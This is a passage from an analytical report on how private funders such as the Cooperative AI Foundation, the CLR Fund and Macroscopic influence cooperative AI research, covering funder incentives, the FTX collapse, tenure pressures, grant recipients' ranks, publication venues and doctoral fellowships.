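Macroscopic's incentives are just as unclear. Research showing that AI agents are dangerous to each other might lead to rules that lower the value of its Anthropic shares. But a donor that cared mainly about those shares would be unlikely to fund such research, and profits from the shares can fund more grants.

Evidence of a funder's influence might be a paper that the funder delayed, a proposal that trustees rejected against their reviewers' advice, or a pattern in the findings. Medical researchers look for such patterns by comparing drug trials sponsored by manufacturers with other drug trials. Cooperative AI has too few papers for a similar comparison.

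Theorems also protect against one kind of influence, because a proof is right or wrong whoever paid for it. But a funder's preferences could affect which assumptions get studied. Suppose a theorist studies two companies' AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can be stable if she assumes that each agent can read the other's code, but both agents defect if she assumes that the code is secret and they meet only once. A company that wants to keep its code secret may prefer a third model, in which the agents meet repeatedly and cooperate without revealing their code. All three theorems would be correct, but a funder who supported only the third project could still leave regulators with a misleading picture.

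Academics can best protect themselves from a funder's influence by having several funders, as the established theorists do. Chakraborty had money from both the NSF and the CLR Fund for the same line of research, and Wellman's group also had money from the US Army. Students whose fellowships come from CAIF are more exposed to its influence.

### Does effective altruist money narrow the field?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues criticised AI safety as a whole in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that the field's founding ideas came from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a leading moral concern. In their account, a close community sustains those ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, each of which recruits people and produces the claims that persuade them.

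CAIF does several of these things for a much smaller subject. A student can learn what cooperative AI is from CAIF's online curriculum, parts of which CAIF uses to prepare people for its summer school. She can then attend the school, enter a CAIF contest, win a CAIF fellowship and eventually apply for a CAIF grant. CAIF decides at each stage which problems matter. If she wants to study how rent-setting software affects tenants in one city, CAIF may consider this too narrow, because it favours work that could lead to benefits on a very large scale. The CLR Fund's managers went further and also weighed whether some applicants shared their concerns.

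One reply is that CAIF is too small to narrow computer science. It paid out about £1.03 million ($1.3 million) in grants and fellowships in 2024, while NSF's main call for computing research has a yearly budget more than 200 times as large. The student with the rent project can apply there. CAIF has also funded peace researchers, psychologists and a specialist in complex systems, which a funder committed to one school of thought would be less likely to do.

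This reply is convincing for academic computing but less so for cooperative AI, where CAIF is the main dedicated funder and can largely decide what counts as part of the field. But the founding authors had defined the subject before CAIF existed, and any new field needs someone to set its boundaries. The criticism would be stronger if CAIF had turned down good work because its conclusions were unwelcome, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

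### The collapse of FTX

A second criticism is that this research depends on a few fortunes, which can disappear or turn out to have dubious origins. The clearest case was the FTX Future Fund, one of the exchange's two philanthropic arms. It started in February 2022 and by the end of June had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, an average of about $500,000, according to a news report on Longterm Wiki. FTX failed that November. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that five of the fund's senior staff had resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Conitzer's founding money and the known CAIF and CLR Fund grants to Wellman, Halpern and Procaccia came from other donors.

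But Macroscopic's own wealth was connected to FTX. Ruairi Donnelly was the exchange's chief of staff when it launched in 2019. Weeks before FTX's digital tokens opened to public trading at $1, he asked to take $562,000 of his salary in tokens at 5 cents each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. At his request, FTX sent the roughly 11.2 million tokens to Macroscopic. They were worth about $11.2 million at the opening price, twenty times the salary he had given up. CryptoPotato relays the *Journal*'s claim, from unnamed sources, that most of the foundation's wealth came from this transfer. Macroscopic had assets of around $200 million in July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

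According to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer replied that the tokens were unpaid wages that never belonged to the exchange, and that nobody had accused his client of misconduct. This matters because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover money it gave away, but they have a much weaker claim on wages it paid. Macroscopic made its commitments to CAIF and Carnegie Mellon in 2021, more than a year before the exchange collapsed, when a university checking the donor would have found no scandal.

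Public money would not have removed the risk of a sudden loss, as the proposed cuts to NSF showed. CAIF's reserves at the end of 2024, all in cash, would have covered about a year and a half of spending at that year's rate if its main donor had stopped paying.

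## Whether tenure pulled against the funders' goals

There is little sign that tenure changed the research that the grants funded, although it gives academics several reasons to avoid the work that mission-driven funders want. The game theory professors who received the money all had tenure already. Most of the American assistant professors who received it worked in machine learning or psychology, where the usual conferences and journals already accepted research on cooperation.

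### What a computer science department rewards

An assistant professor at an American university usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and normally has to leave if the university denies it. Departments often write their own criteria. American University's computer science department, for example, adds specific criteria to the university's general ones (*Tenure and Promotion Guidelines*, 2023). Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, where Vincent Conitzer works, also has its own policy, according to the university's *Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure (RPT) Process*.

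The senior professors in a department read the candidate's record and ask experts elsewhere for letters. Georgia Tech (2026) requires these letters for promotion and tenure but not for its critical review, an earlier check on an assistant professor's progress. The letter writers are usually senior people without close ties to the candidate, and departments ask them to compare the candidate with others at the same stage.

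According to Boston University's *CS Department Faculty Expectations* (2022), a successful candidate has national distinction, contributes significant new knowledge and plays a leading role in the profession. The department weighs publications, citations and outside experts' opinions of the work's long-term significance.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which can confuse deans from other fields. In a memo for the Computing Research Association, David Patterson, Larry Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman warned that counting only journal articles handicaps computer scientists' careers. They wanted software and computer chips to count too, according to an extract in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria*. For a game theorist, the most important conferences are EC, the main conference in economics and computation, and large AI conferences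 such as AAAI and NeurIPS, which reject most submissions.

Committees also consider teaching, the students a candidate has supervised, and grants. A federal grant may impress them more than a private one of the same size because scientists in the field reviewed it and the university receives full overhead. This preference is often unwritten, so it is hard to document. Conitzer and Ariel Procaccia both won NSF awards as assistant professors, long before the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) existed.

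### Where the two sets of demands could clash

A funder that looks for neglected questions wants researchers to work where few others do. This is risky for an assistant professor, since she depends on others in her field to review her papers, cite them and write her tenure letters.

Suppose an assistant professor has time for four projects before her tenure review and needs good papers from at least three. Suppose also that a project on an established topic succeeds 80% of the time and one on a neglected topic 50% of the time. With four established topics, she has an 82% chance of getting her three papers. If she swaps one of them for a neglected topic, her chance falls to 70%, and with four neglected topics it is 31%. A tenured professor who makes the single swap produces 0.3 fewer good papers on average. If the funder thinks a paper on the neglected topic is worth five times as much as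 one on an established topic, it would want both professors to make the swap, but only the assistant professor would lower her chance of tenure by doing so.

Tenure letters are also harder to get in a small subject. A young theorist who trained with Conitzer and published with his students could not easily ask any of them for an independent opinion, and few other senior people know the literature on programs that read each other's code.

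But it is also easier to become a leading figure in a small subject than in auction theory. If others take up the subject, they will cite whoever wrote the first good paper on it. CAIF's retreats and summer schools help by creating the audience that a neglected subject lacks.

Funders who expect advanced AI soon also want results soon, whereas Boston University's experts judge long-term significance. This is less of a problem in computer science, which publishes quickly, than it would be in economics, where a journal can take years to publish an article. Procaccia's paper on combining people's reward functions had a May deadline and appeared in December. Funders and tenure reviewers differ more over which results count. If a theorist finds that two companies' purchasing agents tend to reach deadlock, a two-page warning to both companies might be the most useful thing she could write, but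 it would do little for her tenure case. For that she would need a general theorem about deadlock, which might take another year and be of no use to either company.

Negative results can also be hard to publish. An experimenter who spends a year finding that a training method does not make agents more cooperative has saved others from repeating the work, but reviewers at the main conferences may not see a contribution. Theorists have this problem much less, because a proof that something is impossible or hard to compute is a respectable result. An example is Conitzer's early result on the difficulty of finding the best equilibrium of a game.

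Surveys and research agendas help a new field but are rarely enough for tenure. Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda appeared at AAAI in 2023, in a track for the association's senior members, so an assistant professor would have had trouble publishing it there.

Benchmarks are easier to reconcile with tenure. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and a popular benchmark collects citations from everyone who uses it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then an assistant professor at MIT, used his CAIF grant to run a contest at NeurIPS 2023. The contest added scenarios that tested bargaining, coordination and commitment to Melting Pot, an existing set of test scenarios for learning agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for $10,000 in prizes. For that sum, he got all these teams to work on his problem, which helped both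 him and the foundation. A theorist would gain less from running such a contest, since her colleagues mostly judge her on theorems.

The most ordinary conflict is over grants that pay little overhead. A dean might prefer a federal award to a private grant of the same size that caps overhead at 10%, as the CLR Fund does, but would still prefer the private grant to none, and NSF rejects about four proposals in five. A small private grant can also pay for the first results that make a later NSF proposal convincing.

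### The recipients' ranks

The table lists the people who led CAIF's grants and the two academics who had CLR Fund grants for their own research. It leaves out students whose studies the CLR Fund supported. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Michael Wellman's and Arif Ahmed's ranks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published Sophia Hatz's. The other ranks are based on what is publicly known about the researchers' careers, and a few could be wrong by one step if a promotion came close to the start of the grant.

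| Recipient and institution | Rank when funded | Tenured or permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Economics and computation** | | |
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | Full professor | Yes |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | Full professor | Yes |
| David Parkes, Harvard | Full professor | Yes |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser, Harvard | Postdoc | No |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | Full professor | Yes |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan (CAIF and CLR Fund) | Full professor | Yes |
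| Mithun Chakraborty, Michigan | Research scientist | No |
| **Other fields** | | |
| Jakob Foerster, Oxford | Associate professor | Probably not yet |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | Postdoc | No |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Assistant professor | No |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | Doctoral student | No |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | Tenure-track professor | No |
| Tobias Gerstenberg, Stanford | Assistant professor | No |
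| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Assistant professor | No |
| Natasha Jaques, Washington | Assistant professor | No |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | Associate professor | Yes |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | Assistant professor | No |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | Assistant professor | No |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | Researcher at a nonprofit | No |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | Associate professor | Probably |
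| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | Full professor | Yes |
| Arif Ahmed, Cambridge (CLR Fund) | Reader, one step below professor | Yes |

All five American professors in economics and computation had tenure, compared with two of the eight in other fields. Five people drawn at random from these thirteen would all have tenure about 1.6% of the time, or 4.4% if Sadigh had already been promoted. The pattern is therefore probably not pure chance, but that does not mean untenured theorists stayed away because of tenure.

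The funders may have wanted established researchers. Reputation clearly mattered for Conitzer, whom CAIF chose without a competition, and for Wellman, whose accomplishments the CLR Fund's managers cited when they disagreed about his project. Reviewers may also rely more on reputation when they judge theory, because a theorist often can't show in advance that a theorem will be true or useful. But CAIF backed six American assistant professors in other fields, so it had no general preference for seniority.

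Untenured theorists may not have applied. An assistant professor in economics and computation would naturally apply first for NSF's early-career award, which brings prestige as well as money. CAIF could settle this by publishing the ranks and fields of its roughly 350 applicants in 2024. If few were untenured theorists, tenure might be keeping them away. If many applied and failed, the cause would be their proposals or how CAIF judged them.

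A third explanation, the age of the fields, is the most convincing. Universities have hired many machine learning researchers in the past decade, so there are more assistant professors in machine learning to fund. Research on how language models negotiate is also newer than research on equilibria, and younger people tend to do it. This could explain the whole difference between the two groups even if no funder or candidate thought about tenure, but five theorists are too few to tell.

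The two untenured theorists in the table, Gerstgrasser and Chakraborty, each shared a grant with a tenured professor. This is a sensible way to divide the risk, because the senior partner's job doesn't depend on the project and the junior partner gains from the papers if the project succeeds. Neither theorist was an assistant professor with a tenure deadline, but a postdoc looking for a professorship needs papers at the same conferences as an assistant professor does.

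### Where the funded papers appeared

The best-documented results of the funded work went to ordinary academic venues, which suggests that the funders' demands did not conflict badly with academic ones. If they had, the work would have ended up in blog posts and reports, as some of it may have.

| Work | Venue |
|---|---|
| Conitzer and Oesterheld's research agenda | AAAI, 2023 |
| Two papers from Conitzer's lab, on players that simulate each other and agents that forget | International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2023 |
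| Procaccia's paper on policy aggregation | NeurIPS, 2024 |
| Wellman group's paper on better payoff estimates | Conference on Web and Internet Economics, 2022 |
| Khan's project on influencing how opponents learn | International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, 2024 |
| Hadfield-Menell's contest | NeurIPS competition programme, 2023 |
| Barfuss's paper on collective cooperation | *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, forthcoming at the end of 2024 |

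Tenure committees recognise these venues, and several are among the most selective in AI. None of the seven entries is from EC, although the list is incomplete. The AI conferences may suit this work better because their reviewers already accept that the players in a game could be programs.

The list is biased towards success because it omits failed projects and papers that every conference rejected. CAIF's grant summaries also seldom include a project's outcome. The evidence shows that researchers could satisfy both sets of demands at once, but not how many ideas they dropped because no conference would have accepted them.

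### What patient money does

How long a grant lasts, and what happens when the work fails, may affect how much risk a researcher takes. The best evidence is from medical research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints people for five years, usually renews them at least once, and phases out funding for those it doesn't renew. Its investigators can change direction when they like. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a defined project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

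The economists compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were funded mostly by the NIH. They chose prizewinners because the institute selects exceptional scientists, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would have been unfair. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the investigators, and then measured how each group's output changed.

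The Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also moved further from their earlier topics and published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

Hits and flops both increased, as one would expect if researchers took more risks. But flops rose about as fast as total output, so a given paper was no more likely to be a flop than before, while it was about 40% more likely to be a hit (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). The change of topics is therefore stronger evidence of risk-taking than the failures are.

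The study has important limits. Howard Hughes did not choose investigators at random, and its committees may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. Adjusting for past publications cannot fully correct for this. The institute also gives its investigators a lot of money and prestige, so bigger laboratories, rather than tolerance of failure, could explain the extra hits. A theorist who needs only students and time may also respond differently from a biologist.

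If the result does carry over, the mission-driven funders gave their longest and most flexible funding to the person who needed it least. Conitzer's founding gifts had no fixed project and could last about six years, which is close to the Howard Hughes model, but he had been a full professor for a decade. The assistant professors had CAIF project grants, which last at most two years. An assistant professor would need about three in a row to cover the years before a tenure decision, and would have to show results from each to be confident of the next. The 2026 joint call, with its yearly funding decisions, is stricter still.

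### Buy-outs, early-career grants and fellowships

The funders have tried several ways to give researchers more time for research, including paying for teaching buy-outs. The CLR Fund lists four, worth about $134,000 in total. Three went to doctoral students and one to Ahmed, who already had a permanent post, so none went to an academic waiting for a tenure decision. The fund's managers expected the first, for the philosophy student Daniel Kokotajlo, to double his research hours.

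Ahmed's grant led to the kind of work universities reward. Cambridge University Press published his planned book, *Evidential Decision Theory*, in 2021. Kokotajlo later left academic philosophy to forecast AI development, so the philosophy job market no longer had much influence on which problems he chose.

Teaching buy-outs may suit assistant professors less well. Their departments often already give them lighter teaching in the first years, and tenure committees want evidence that they can teach.

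The Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track is better suited to postdocs who need a strong paper before applying for professorships than to assistant professors. The foundation expects most applicants to be within two or three years of their doctorate, although it will consider slightly more senior people, and it wants one person to do most of the work. Many assistant professors are already past that point when they are hired, and a grant for one person does not help them build a group. At Caltech, however, researchers who are not tenured or tenure-track faculty, such as postdocs, need approval from their division chair and the vice provost for research before they can apply.

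CAIF also supports programmes outside universities. In 2024 it paid £54,544 to MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and £14,533 to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), according to its accounts. The PIBBSS fellowship has a track for cooperative AI, according to CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Researchers in these programmes don't need to think about tenure unless they return to a university. Two of the 2026 doctoral fellows came from MATS.

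The doctoral fellowships are the largest of these efforts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts give 150 applications for the first round, but its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177, perhaps because the lower figure excludes incomplete applications. The higher figure would lower the success rate from 11% to 9%, and it fits the foundation's description of the 2026 total as a 35% rise.

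| Round | Applications | Places | With money for living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 150 or 177 | 16 | 8 |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | Probably 2 or 3 |

CAIF did not say how many of the 2026 fellows would receive money for living costs, but it described those who would as the top 1% of applicants. Taken literally, that is two or three people, down from eight. Each can receive up to $120,000 over three years. The remaining fellows receive budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with invitations to CAIF's events. These are useful, but they don't replace a teaching job or a supervisor's grant.

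A fellowship can ease a supervisor's problem with tenure because a student with some funding of her own can pursue a neglected question at little risk to the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation could also renew its first fellowships for up to three years, even if the research had moved away from the original proposal. This is close to the freedom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators, though on a much smaller scale.

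Many fellows joined groups that CAIF already knew. Six of the 16 in the first round and three of the 14 in the second had a supervisor who had received a CAIF grant. Conitzer supervised two of these nine, and only one, Vinitsky's student Daphne Cornelisse, clearly had an American assistant professor as a supervisor. Another first-round fellow was already a research engineer at CAIF, whose staff chose the fellows together with outside experts. Good students may well choose supervisors who work on cooperative AI, so these links are weak evidence of favouritism. But it means the fellowships have mostly not gone to students of untenured theorists.

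Fellows who become professors will face the tenure system themselves. A student who began a fellowship in 2025, finished her doctorate in 2028 and went straight into an assistant professorship would come up for tenure around 2034. Until then, she would have the same reasons as anyone else seeking tenure to write papers that the main conferences accept.
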